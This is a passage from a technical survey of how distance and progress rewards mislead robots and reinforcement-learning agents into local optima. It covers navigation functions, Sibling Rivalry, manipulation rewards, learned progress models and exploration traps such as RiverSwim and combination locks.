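In the pocket on the grid, the goal would pull such a robot to the right, the back wall would push it to the left, and it would stop where the two forces cancel. Khatib acknowledged that the robot can stop at a local minimum before reaching the goal, and attributed this to the method's reliance on local information about the surroundings. Local tricks could free the robot from some of these positions, but Khatib expected complex tasks to require a higher-level planner that supplies intermediate goals.

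Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, call such traps perhaps the best-known problem with the approach. On their robot CARMEL, a program that detected signs of a trap called a global planner to find a new path. They had tried simpler escape rules, but these were likely to produce roundabout routes. They also describe how the two sides of a doorway repel the robot at once, producing a combined force that points straight away from the opening. The repulsion, meant to prevent collisions, can therefore block a route that attraction to the goal would have left open. They eventually abandoned potential fields, largely because the robot oscillated near walls and in narrow corridors.

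Elon Rimon and Daniel Koditschek designed potentials that have no false minima. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, lists the conditions. A navigation function is smooth, has its only local minimum at the goal, takes its highest value everywhere along the obstacles' edges, and has no flat stretches. A robot that follows it downhill reaches the goal from almost every starting point. When there are obstacles to go round, no smooth function can guide the robot from every starting point. Behind a round pillar, for example, there is a point where going left and going right are equally good and the slope is zero. A robot placed exactly there stays put, but a slight nudge to either side sends it round the pillar.

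In *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (1990), Rimon and Koditschek start with a disc that has smaller discs cut out of it as obstacles. They already had a formula for a navigation function on that space. They then stretch the space until the round obstacles match the real ones, and the function keeps its single minimum throughout. The real obstacles can include a U-shaped wall, represented as a chain of simpler overlapping shapes.

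Rimon and Koditschek's method requires knowledge of the entire map. The designer must supply the centre of each shape and an equation for its boundary, specify how the shapes overlap, and give bounds on features such as the gaps between them. For a robot with many joints, this information must describe the space of joint positions, where the shapes of obstacles are much less obvious than in the room. Rimon and Koditschek called the assumption of perfect information obviously unrealistic and left relaxing it to later work.

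Loizou and Rimon (2021), in *Correct-by-Construction Navigation Functions with Application to Sensor Based Robot Navigation*, adjust the navigation function whenever the robot discovers a new obstacle. *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024) presents a controller that works from sensor readings without a map and provably reaches the goal from almost everywhere. But its proof requires strongly convex obstacles, which bulge outwards everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't cover the dead end inside a U-shaped obstacle.

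### Sibling Rivalry

Distance-to-goal rewards can create the same trap in reinforcement learning, although the agent might learn its own way out. *Keeping Your Distance*, a 2019 paper on goal-reaching tasks by Alexander Trott and three colleagues at Salesforce Research, first reproduces the trap on a bent circular track. The agent takes five steps along the track and then receives a reward of minus its straight-line distance to the goal. One point on the track is closer to the goal than the points on either side of it, and the policy learned to stop there. That point's basin of attraction is the set of policies from which further training makes the agent's final positions converge on it.

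When they added a bonus for ending far from the false optimum, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. On a new task, though, nobody knows where the false optimum is. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates its position from the agent's own behaviour. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, start and goal, and each attempt treats the place where the other ended as a point to avoid. If an attempt ends in state s, its reward is:

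- r′(s) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ
- r′(s) = min[0, d(s, ḡ) − d(s, g)] otherwise

Here d is the straight-line distance, g is the goal, δ is the radius around the goal that counts as success, and ḡ is where the other attempt ended.

On the grid, if both attempts end at D, each receives 0 − 3 = −3. If one ends at D and the other ends somewhere on the way out, the second receives −3, −3, −3, −2.86, −2.56, −2.24, −1.61, −0.59, 0, 0, 0 or 1 for the cells in the table, from D to G. The reward no longer falls at the four steps where it did before. For any dead end ḡ where the other attempt finishes, no final position s can score below −d(ḡ, g), the score for also ending at ḡ, because the triangle inequality means that d(s, g) can't exceed d(s, ḡ) + d(ḡ, g).

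The attempt that stayed at D also benefits from the distance between the two endpoints. If the other attempt ended at column 2, row 5, the one at D receives its distance from that endpoint minus its distance from the goal, 2.83 − 3 = −0.17, which would teach the agent to keep stopping at D. Sibling Rivalry therefore leaves the attempt closer to the goal out of the policy update unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a distance ε of each other. If one attempt reaches the goal and the other fails, the failed attempt's distances from the goal and from the other endpoint nearly cancel, so it receives about 0, as it would under the sparse reward.

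The main tests used two mazes. In the first, the agent was a point moving through a 10-by-10 maze, and its input included its own coordinates and the goal's but not the walls. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to walk from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other. Two of the methods compared, hindsight relabelling and a curiosity bonus, learned from the sparse reward. Hindsight relabelling treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal, and the curiosity bonus rewards transitions that the agent predicts badly. The table shows how many of five training runs found the goal.

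| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 1 | 3 |
| Curiosity bonus | 1 | 2 |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |

Five runs are too few to rank the two methods with intermediate results, but a difference of five successes to none is unlikely to be luck. In the point maze, the agent with the plain distance reward consistently learned to follow a corridor along the top that does not lead to the goal.

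Sibling Rivalry depends on choosing ε well. In the point maze, when ε was too small, the method discarded so many of the closer attempts that the agent wandered and progressed slowly. When ε was too large, the agent settled in the same corridor as with the plain reward. In longer U-shaped mazes, where nearly every position on the way out is further from the goal than the dead end, a narrower range of values worked. The designer must therefore try several values of ε, though without needing to know where the trap is, and this search gets harder as the distance becomes more misleading.

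Trott and colleagues also found a local optimum in a task without walls. An agent had to copy a pattern onto a grid by switching pixels on and off, with a reward based on the number of wrong pixels. It could finish the pattern without ever adding an error. But early in training, when it acted almost at random, switching a pixel on usually added an error, so the agent learned never to switch any pixels. Sibling Rivalry solved this task too.

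### What other repairs have to know

Each of the other common repairs draws on some information that the plain distance reward lacks:

| Repair | Information required |
|---|---|
| Walking distance | A map during training, or a way to build one |
| Learned distance | Recorded movements that cover the routes |
| Waypoints | At least a rough route |
| Goals of growing difficulty | Which goals are within reach, and the freedom to set them |
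| Sibling Rivalry | The agent's position and the goal's, and a workable ε |

Walking distance is easiest to use in simulation, where the software already has the map. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) trains an agent in simulated buildings. Its reward is the decrease in walking distance at each step, plus 2.5 for reaching the goal, minus a tiny penalty for time. The agent failed completely without the distance term. Once trained, it doesn't need the map, because it doesn't use the reward when it acts. Designers can also remove the distance term partway through training. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021), agents that had learned to reach the goal continued to do so after the term was removed, although omitting it from the start could have made the reward too sparse.

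The map can also provide training targets. *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (2024) computes the direction in which walking distance to the goal falls fastest at each position, and trains a network to predict that direction from the straight-line direction to the goal and distance-sensor readings. The network can learn what the entrance to a dead end tends to look like, but it has no information about what lies beyond the range of its sensors.

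On the grid, a single waypoint at column 2, row 5 would be enough to guide the agent to G. The straight-line distance to the waypoint falls at every step on the way out of the pocket, and from there the distance to G falls at every step, but someone has to know where to put the waypoint. In the ant maze, a high-level policy chose a new subgoal for the ant every 20 steps, and when its own reward was the plain distance to the final goal, it got stuck behind the wall too. A hierarchy of goals therefore leaves the high-level policy with the same problem unless it has information that the low-level policy lacks.

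Practising on nearby goals first can make the same maze much easier. Earlier versions of the ant maze drew goals from the whole corridor, so the ant could learn to reach nearby goals before distant ones. Trott and colleagues placed every goal at the far end because they did not want to assume that a task comes with a series of easier tasks to practise on.

### Results from 2026

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared walking distance with straight-line distance in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent crosses a small grid divided by a line of lava with one opening, and it sees only the cells around it. They used each distance as a potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and fixed their statistical tests before running the experiment. With the larger of two fields of view, the success rate averaged over training was 0.84 with walking distance, 0.56 with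 the sparse reward and 0.45 with straight-line distance, over ten runs each. The last two were statistically indistinguishable, so straight-line distance gave no measurable benefit. In the final tests, agents trained with straight-line distance ran out of time on the near side of the lava in 23% of episodes, compared with 6% for walking distance.

The walking-distance reward didn't help on a similar grid with an ordinary wall instead of lava, where the sparse reward already worked well and left little to improve. With the smaller field of view, 3 of the 10 walking-distance runs on that grid never learned the task, while every sparse-reward run did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not establish why.

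They also cite drone experiments from the same year in which the choice of distance measure mattered more. At a flight speed of 9 metres per second, the success rate was 0% with straight-line distance and 43.75% with walking distance.

A drone in an unfamiliar building has no map for computing the length of the shortest route to its goal. In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a simulated drone build a map from a forward-facing depth camera. The program treats unexplored space as open, finds the shortest route to the goal on the map so far, and rewards the drone for shortening that route. When the camera shows that a passage is closed, the estimated distance jumps and the drone receives a penalty. Flying into a dead end and out again therefore earns no net reward.

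ScanDreamer reached the goal in 96.3% of test flights, compared with 59.6% for AirDreamer, an earlier system with a straight-line progress reward and the same amount of training. The gap was widest where the shortest route was at least twice the straight-line distance. ScanDreamer succeeded in 94.2% of those flights and AirDreamer in 22.9%. In just over half of the flights in which AirDreamer ran out of time, it had covered more than a fifth of the straight-line distance to the goal but less than a fifth of the distance along the shortest route, as an agent in a dead end would.

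ScanDreamer differs from AirDreamer in its use of a map as well as its reward. When Gao and colleagues gave AirDreamer the walking-distance reward alone, its success rate fell from 59.6% to 51.6%. They suggest, but did not test, that this happened because the reward changes whenever the program maps a new wall, and an agent that can't see the map can't predict this. When they also gave the agent the map, both as an input and for simulating flights during training, success rose to 90.3%. They did not try the map with the straight-line reward, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the better distance measure and how much from remembering where the walls are.

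Learned distances don't need a map, but they can have the same error. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) studies agents that represent states and goals as points in an abstract space and prefer actions that bring the two closer together. With ordinary Euclidean geometry, the learned distance tended to direct the agent towards the wall. Hyperbolic geometry, which has more room for branching routes, removed this bias. Euclidean networks can also learn the branching structure, but may need to be much deeper.

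The quality of a learned distance also depends on the recorded movements behind it. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, compare several methods that learn from such recordings and then have to reach goals without further practice. One of them, HILP, arranges states so that the distance between two of them reflects the time needed to travel from one to the other. Forward-backward (FB) representations instead predict which states a policy will go on to visit. These are the success rates, in percent, for an ant in a medium-sized maze:

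| Recorded movements | HILP | FB | Sparse-TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long routes through the maze | 83.6 | 73.0 | 85.4 |
| Short stretches to be joined together | 50.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 |
| Undirected exploration | 2.0 | 51.6 | 26.6 |

HILP's learned distance worked nearly as well as the best method when the recordings contained complete routes, but was almost useless when they contained only exploration. The exploration recordings did contain usable information about the maze, since FB reached the goal about half the time with them. Nakshbandi and colleagues attribute their own method's gains to an inferred reward that peaks more sharply at the goal, and support this by correlating that reward with straight-line distance. In a maze, this correlation doesn't show whether the reward leads around the walls, because a reward equal to minus the straight-line distance would correlate perfectly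 while ignoring them.

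## Progress rewards in robot manipulation

Suppose a robot arm must push a box to a target on an empty table, and its reward is minus the distance between the two. Doing nothing can become a local optimum, even though the straight path to the target is clear and the reward rises all the way along it. Until the robot has learned to aim, a push is slightly more likely to increase the distance than to reduce it, while leaving the box alone keeps the reward unchanged.

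### What a clumsy push costs

Suppose the box is d centimetres from its target and the robot knocks it m centimetres in a random direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the direction of the target, the new squared distance is d² + m² − 2dm cos θ. The cosine averages to zero over all directions, so the squared distance rises by m² on average. A 5 cm knock to a box 20 cm away raises it from 400 to 425 cm² on average. About 46% of directions bring the box closer, but the increases in squared distance in the other directions outweigh the decreases. The larger the knock relative to the remaining distance, the less likely it is to bring the box closer. A 10 cm knock to a box 10 cm away brings it closer in only a third of directions, and the average distance grows to 12.7 cm.

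A sparse reward is the same whether the box is 20 cm or 25 cm from the goal, so it doesn't penalize a bad push. Pushing also takes little skill to become worthwhile, because at 20 cm any 5 cm push within about 80 degrees of the right direction brings the box closer. The robot could learn to aim that well with practice, but the distance reward discourages it from practising. The pixel-copying agent that learned never to switch on a pixel had the same problem.

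### The shaped-reward test of 2017

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, tested distance rewards on a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. They used three tasks:

- **Pushing:** move a box to a target on the table, with the fingers locked.
- **Sliding:** hit a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach and stops there.
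- **Pick-and-place:** lift a box to a target in the air. Half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper.

The learner was DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. The sparse reward was 0 when the object was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. With this reward, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. When hindsight relabelling was added, which the later maze tests also used, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

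Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with rewards of this form:

r = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p

Here g is the target, s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and p is the power the distance is raised to. Setting λ to 0 gives minus the distance after each action, and setting it to 1 gives the decrease in distance. DDPG failed on every task with every reward tested from this family, with or without relabelling, though minus the squared distance did best. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

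DDPG without relabelling failed under both kinds of reward, so its results provide little evidence about distance rewards. The better evidence comes from DDPG with relabelling, which went from near-perfect success to failure when only the reward changed.

Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the distance reward differs too much from the test of success. A robot that pushes a box from 20 cm to 8 cm from the target has removed 84% of the squared distance but still fails, because the box had to end within 7 cm of the target. The other is that the reward penalises moving the box the wrong way, which hinders exploration. In some experiments, the robot learned not to touch the box at all.

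That behaviour supports the penalty explanation, because a mismatch between the reward and the success test would more naturally produce boxes that stop just short of the target. But the penalty is probably not the whole cause. The robots avoided the box in only some of the experiments, and relabelling should have softened the penalty, since a relabelled push counts as having ended exactly at its goal.

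The paper also describes a toy problem in which a distance reward works. The agent has to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, so it can undo any mistake with a single flip. A robot that has knocked a box aside, by contrast, may need several accurate pushes to bring it back. Dense rewards can also work in manipulation, and Andrychowicz and colleagues cite another 2017 system that learned to stack bricks with a reward made of five carefully weighted terms.

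A similar failure appears in *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The researchers wrote a dense cost for a planner, combining terms such as the distance to the goal, the distance from gripper to object and a penalty for falling. They then trained FastTD3, a descendant of DDPG, on the same cost. The table compares FastTD3's success rates with those of a policy that learned from a sparse reward and recordings of the planner.

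| Task | Dense cost | Sparse reward and recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a location | 100% | 98% |
| Pushing a box | 0% | 99% |
| Setting a tire upright | 0% | 100% |
| Rolling a tire | 2% | 98% |

The dense cost worked for the one task that didn't involve moving an object. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dense cost, since the sparse reward also failed on the complex tasks without the recordings. Schuck and colleagues blame an incompatibility between the cost and reinforcement learning rather than the learning algorithms.

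The planner solved these tasks with the dense cost. It simulated 256 one-second action sequences from the same state and continued from the best one. It could therefore reject a sequence with a clumsy contact before executing it, while the learning agent had to make the contact and receive the bad score.

### Why paying for progress can favour stalling

Distance is a poor measure of progress for folding a shirt or plugging in a cable. Researchers therefore train vision-language models, which process images and text together, to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. *Robo-Dopamine* trains such a model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. The model uses several camera views to estimate progress Φ, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion.

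The obvious reward is the increase in estimated progress at each step, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, the increases add up to the final progress minus the initial progress. With a discount factor γ, the sum over an endless episode is:

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The starting value is fixed, so the agent maximises a weighted average of its progress over time. It gains from reaching a high-progress state early and from staying there.

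If a robot at 0.9 is certain to complete the task, finishing is still better than stalling, because it gains 0.1 and waiting gains nothing. Waiting can be better when the last step is risky. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a failed attempt drops the part for good, so that progress falls to 0. Attempting the step then yields a reward of 0.1 with probability q and −0.9 otherwise, so it beats waiting only if q is above 90%.

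If the robot could never succeed more than 90% of the time, waiting is optimal under this reward, so the reward is misspecified. If practice could raise its success rate above 90%, waiting is only a local optimum and the reward is deceptive.

Robo-Dopamine's correction adds a reward of 1 for completion and discounts the new progress value:

r = success reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Waiting at 0.9 now earns a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 per step, which adds up to −0.9 over an endless wait, after discounting. Dropping the part also earns −0.9, so an attempt with any chance of success is better than waiting. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a discounted difference of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged.

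In tests on three real-world tasks, the success rate was 85.0% with the full method and 41.3% without the correction. The uncorrected robots reached states that were "good enough" and stayed there, as the derivation predicts. The tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from the discounting. In the example, adding the success reward to the raw increase would already lower the required chance of success from 90% to 45%.

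The correction also relies on the progress model to detect success. The robot receives the success reward when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so it can receive this reward for an unfinished task if the model overestimates progress. In a test on 180 recorded attempts, the model correctly classified 167 as successful, partly successful or failed.

Robo-Dopamine has an optional safeguard for unfamiliar situations, where such errors are more likely. It compares a progress estimate measured from the start of the task with one measured back from the goal, and gives less weight to the new estimate when the two disagree. With the sensitivity used in simulation, estimates of 0.72 and 0.68 get a weight of 0.94, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 get about 0.001.

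### False positives in learned rewards

A learned reward model can miss real progress or reward progress that didn't happen. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied both errors in video games and grid worlds, not on robot arms. Their reward models represented the agent's behaviour and a written instruction as lists of numbers and rewarded the agent according to how similar the lists were. The models gave high scores even when recordings were played backwards or a "not" was added to the instruction. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

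Huang and colleagues compared these rewards with an exploration bonus for unfamiliar observations. The table shows results for one of their two reward models. Higher scores mean more consistent success on the parts of each task.

| Added to the task's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Learned reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
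| Learned reward and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |

In Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks, adding the learned reward to the exploration bonus cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3. The bonus evidently wasn't enough to overcome the misleading reward. The drop in Crafter, a survival game, is harder to interpret because the agent had to follow a fixed list of instructions that didn't cover events such as a zombie attack. Even an accurate reward for following them might have lowered its score.

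In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into a reward based on the game's internal state. They either removed some of the correct rewards or added small false ones, worth 0.1 each, at some locations on the map. The false rewards did more harm, although the two error rates are not directly comparable because one is a share of the rewarded states and the other a share of the map. The result is plausible because an agent that misses a reward can still learn from the others, whereas a false reward encourages it to repeat the wrong behaviour.

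Their remedy gives the agent a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a high threshold. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the model marks as complete too often. Combined with the exploration bonus, this raised the Minigrid score to 57.7 and the Montezuma score to 0.267, both higher than with the bonus alone. In Crafter, the combination scored only 11.0, still well below the 19.7 for the bonus alone.

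### Coarser rewards and fading out

In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared coarse and fine rewards on ten long simulated manipulation tasks. Their policy had already learned from demonstrations to turn camera images and instructions into movements. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it with one of three rewards: one for completing the whole task, one that also rewarded each completed subtask, or one that also rewarded continuous progress.

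They used two training methods, PPO and SAPO. PPO is a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. When a robot completes three subtasks and fails the fourth, PPO's usual calculation also lowers the estimated merit of the actions that completed the first three. SAPO, their modification of PPO, reduces this effect at the boundary between subtasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

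| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 78.2 | 87.8 |
| Each subtask | 80.2 | 89.4 |
| Continuous progress | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| Continuous progress, faded out | not tested | 89.6 |

Under SAPO, the subtask reward beat the finer one by 0.4 percentage points, and fading out the finer reward added 0.6. With 50 trials on each of ten tasks, these gaps amount to two and three trials, too few to rank the rewards. Under PPO, the finest reward did best. Switching from PPO to SAPO with the whole-task reward gained 9.6 points, far more than any change of reward did.

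Zhang and colleagues faded out the progress reward by multiplying it by a weight that fell steadily during training. They reasoned that progress rewards help a weak policy find successes, but later dilute the success reward and favour local gains. As the weight approaches zero, an agent earns almost nothing for stalling in a nearly finished state. But fading can't help a policy that has never completed the task.

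The evidence that fading is necessary is mixed. Huang and colleagues discuss an earlier method in which fading the extra reward guarantees that the agent ends up solving the original task. But its developers kept the reward's weight fixed in four of their five test environments, and the agent still learned the best policy faster than without the extra reward.

Timing mattered more for the planner recordings in Schuck and colleagues' experiments. At first, half of the training data came from these recordings, and the program removed them once the robot succeeded in 10% of its attempts. When the recordings stayed in the data, progress slowed, and the robot mastered neither tire task within the training limit.

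### When adding a dense reward helped

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the dense reward throughout training. They trained a progress model on about 27,000 recordings, including simulated collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. The model's score falls after such failures. Leaving failures out of the training data raised the average error from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with failures in the training data, the error on recordings of real robots was 0.259.

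In simulation, they added the progress score to the success reward and scaled it so that its total over an episode could not exceed 1, the reward for success. If rewards aren't discounted, a robot that lingers near completion can't earn more than one that finishes. Over 500 trials per checkpoint, the combined reward matched or improved on the success reward alone.

On a real arm, each group of actions earned the progress score minus a penalty of 1, which no longer applied once the task was complete. Waiting at a progress of 0.9 therefore earned -0.1 each time. Adding the progress score to the penalty raised success from 6 to 8 out of 10 at stacking cups and from 4 to 7 out of 10 at putting a ball in a basket. These results are encouraging, but the test was small.

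The policies in AtomicRL and DenseReward started with much more skill than the 2017 arm. They had learned from demonstrations how to approach and grasp objects, so contact was less likely to lower their score, and at least some of their attempts succeeded. Both papers also kept a reward or penalty tied to completing the task, whereas the 2017 test replaced the success reward with a distance reward. A fairer test would add a distance reward to the success reward and train two copies of the same arm, one starting untrained and one already able to push a box.

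## Small nearby rewards and random exploration

A robot that has learned from demonstrations can already earn some of the reward its designers care about, but an agent that starts with no skill first has to find that reward by chance. A smaller reward near its starting point can make this far less likely, even if the smaller reward doesn't measure progress. The usual ways of exploring keep an agent near whatever has earned it reward so far, so the smaller reward only has to be easy to find.

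### Epsilon-greedy exploration on a river

The most common random exploration method is epsilon-greedy. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of its actions at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the action it considers worse 5% of the time. It makes each random choice independently of the last, so it takes many short detours and almost no long ones.

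*Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test called RiverSwim. A swimmer starts at the first of six positions in a river that flows to the left. Swimming left always succeeds and gives a reward of 5 in the first position. Swimming right gives a reward of 10,000 in the last position and nothing elsewhere. An attempt to swim right moves the swimmer forward with probability 0.40 from the first position and 0.35 from the others. Otherwise the swimmer stays put or drifts back. An episode lasts 200 steps, so always swimming left earns a total reward of 1,000, a tenth of the reward for swimming right once in the last position. A swimmer that always headed right would reach the last position in only about 14 steps if the current never pushed it back.

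A swimmer that always chooses right has a probability of 0.40 × 0.35⁴, or about 0.006, of reaching the last position in an unbroken run of five successful strokes. A swimmer that acts at random must also choose right five times in a row, which multiplies the probability by (1/2)⁵. Once the swimmer has found the reward of 5 and prefers left, it chooses right only 1/20 of the time at ε = 0.1, so the factor falls to (1/20)⁵.

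The swimmer can also fall back and still reach the last position, so counting only unbroken runs overstates the difficulty. The average waits below include every route to that position but are calculated as if a stroke to the right never moves the swimmer back, so the true waits are somewhat longer.

| | Random actions | Prefers left, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unbroken run | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 530 million |
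| Average wait | 800 steps | 450 million steps |
| Average wait with 20 positions | 2 billion steps | 9 × 10³² steps |

Without the small reward of 5, an agent with equal estimates for both actions would choose between them at random and reach the last position after about 800 steps, or four episodes. On this short river, nearly all of the delay therefore comes from the small reward rather than from sparsity. On a river with 20 positions, sparsity alone would keep most learners from finding the reward at the end.

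Störck and colleagues also test agents on DeepSea, a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent moves down one row at each step and one column to the left or right. It receives a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N, so the best total is 0.99 and every other route gives zero or slightly less. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't solve the task by repeating one action.

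A random agent finds the treasure with probability 2^−N, about one in a million when N = 20. Until it does, moving left looks better in every cell it has tried, although the penalties along the correct route total only 0.01.

The same calculation works for any task with A actions in which exactly one is correct at each of H steps. A random agent succeeds with probability (1/A)^H, so it needs about A^H episodes to succeed once. An epsilon-greedy agent that prefers a wrong action at every step succeeds with probability (ε/A)^H. A misleading reward nearby can therefore multiply the number of episodes needed by as much as (1/ε)^H. The actual factor is usually smaller, because an agent forms preferences only in states it has visited.

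### Exploring for longer

Designers usually start with ε near 1 and reduce it during training, so the agent may find the distant reward before it settles on the small one. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested reducing ε at two speeds on a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid where holes end the episode and ice can send the agent in an unintended direction. A goal worth 0.25 lay five moves from the start, and a goal worth 1 lay in the opposite corner, 14 moves away. Reaching either goal ended the episode.

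They trained 32 Q-learning agents with each schedule for two million steps. Six of the 32 ended up reaching the near goal more often than the far one when ε fell to 0.01 over the first million steps, and none did when it fell over the full two million. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The result with the slower schedule suggests that the far goal is worth more even after discounting, so the six agents had settled on a local optimum.

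The paper is mainly about a method that multiplies rewards by a slowly growing factor during training, which gives recent experience more weight. In the same test, no agent was trapped under the slow schedule when the factor grew by up to 10% per 100,000 steps. When it grew by 50%, 94% of agents were trapped under the fast schedule and 59% under the slow one. At that rate, a reward of 0.25 counts as much as a reward of 1 collected about 340,000 steps earlier, and the smaller reward is far easier to collect. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents trained this way may need more exploration to avoid deceptive rewards.

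The lake is small enough for random movement to reach the far corner fairly often. In a task where it almost never does, reducing ε more slowly would only prolong an unsuccessful search.

### Combination locks

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, built a task they call a diabolical combination lock. At each step, the agent is in one of two good states or a bad one. Each good state has one correct action out of ten, which leads at random to one of the two good states at the next step. Any other action leads to the bad state, where the agent stays until the episode ends. Completing the lock earns a reward of 1. On a lock of 100 steps, an agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 10^−100. Memorising a sequence of actions doesn't work either, because the two good states usually have different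 correct actions and the agent can't know in advance which one it will be in. The agent also has to infer its current state from a long list of noisy numbers.

The lock also has an anti-shaped reward. When the agent moves from a good state to the bad one, it receives 0.1 with probability one half, or 0.05 on average. After a correct action, the agent can still get this reward by making its mistake at almost any later step. But the reward for a mistake comes immediately, while the agent can learn the value of a correct action only by exploring the steps after it. Discounting also makes an early mistake worth more than a late one.

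Misra and colleagues gave each method up to 10 million episodes to earn half of the best possible reward. Two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, failed on every lock longer than three steps and kept collecting the anti-shaped reward. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar observations let both methods solve locks of up to 25 steps, but not 50 or 100. Misra and colleagues' algorithm, HOMER, solved every length tested. PCID, an earlier algorithm, solved none because it couldn't distinguish the two good states.

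On a lock of eight steps, 10 million random episodes would probably not include a single success, so A2C and PPO might have failed on most of these locks even without the anti-shaped reward. Their failures therefore don't show how much harm that reward does.

In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, Henaff (2019) compared two versions of the lock task to separate the effect of small nearby rewards from that of random exploration. At each step, two of the four actions keep the agent in a good state, and success at the end gives a reward of 5. The sparse version has no other reward. The anti-shaped version adds a reward of 0.1 for moving into the dead state and −1/H for each move to another good state, where H is the number of steps.

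With 20 steps, an immediate mistake gives a total reward of 0.1, a mistake after ten correct steps gives −0.4, and a complete solution gives about 4. The total falls with every correct step until the last one, as in a trap function. A complete solution is still worth about 3.3 with the discount factor of 0.99 that the experiment's DQN used. The reward is therefore deceptive rather than misspecified, because solving the task still earns the most.

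Henaff compared four methods over five training runs each:

| Method | Sparse reward, longer locks | Anti-shaped reward, longer locks |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Does well | Stays at the local optimum |
| PPO | Never finds the reward | Stays at the local optimum |
| PPO with novelty bonus | Succeeds after many episodes | Stays at the local optimum |
| Neural-E3 | Best reward in most runs | Reaches the best reward |

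DQN, Q-learning with a neural network, provides the clearest evidence. The lock and the chance of random success were the same in both versions, and only the rewards along the way changed. PPO's failures are weaker evidence, because sparse rewards alone were enough to make it fail.

DQN's success on the sparse lock, however, depended on replaying surprising experiences often and reducing random exploration almost at once, and another implementation did very poorly. Henaff suggests that the network's initial estimates may have happened to be too high, which would have led it to try new actions. The comparison shows that misleading rewards can make a learner fail even if it can cope with sparse rewards, but it doesn't show that sparse locks are generally easy for DQN.

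Neural-E3 initially ignores the reward. It trains several models to predict what each action will do, and seeks out behaviour for which their predictions differ, since this indicates a lack of data. While exploring, it earned less reward than the algorithms it was compared with. Even after exploring, when Henaff used the learned models to plan for reward, the anti-shaped rewards tended to steer the planner away from the correct actions. Training a DQN on the collected data worked better.

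Dense rewards can also help a learner. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of lock as Misra and colleagues, and added a 30-step version with dense rewards that make it easy for an agent to improve its policy. When every correct step earns a reward, an agent can find the correct actions one at a time. With 30 steps, two good states and ten actions, it has 600 combinations of step, state and action to try, whereas the odds of guessing the whole sequence are 1 in 10³⁰. Their algorithm, BRIEE, used these rewards to learn from fewer episodes. HOMER can't benefit from them because it explores without using rewards, which also protects it from misleading ones.

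### Ways to explore on purpose

An agent can avoid these traps by deliberately exploring unfamiliar states and actions. One approach is optimism, in which every estimate starts too high. If a RiverSwim agent starts with an estimate of 10,000 for every action in every position, it may try left first, but it receives only 5 and lowers that estimate, which leaves right with the higher one. The agent keeps choosing the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't settle on left until it has tested the alternatives. Designers can also use a potential to set the starting values.

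Optimism makes the agent test many useless actions before it gives up on them. With a neural network, it may also wear off too soon, because lowering the estimate for one state can lower the estimates for states the agent hasn't reached. Störck and colleagues keep renewing it. Their program picks states at random, whether or not the agent has visited them, and moves their estimates a fraction η of the way towards a baseline b:

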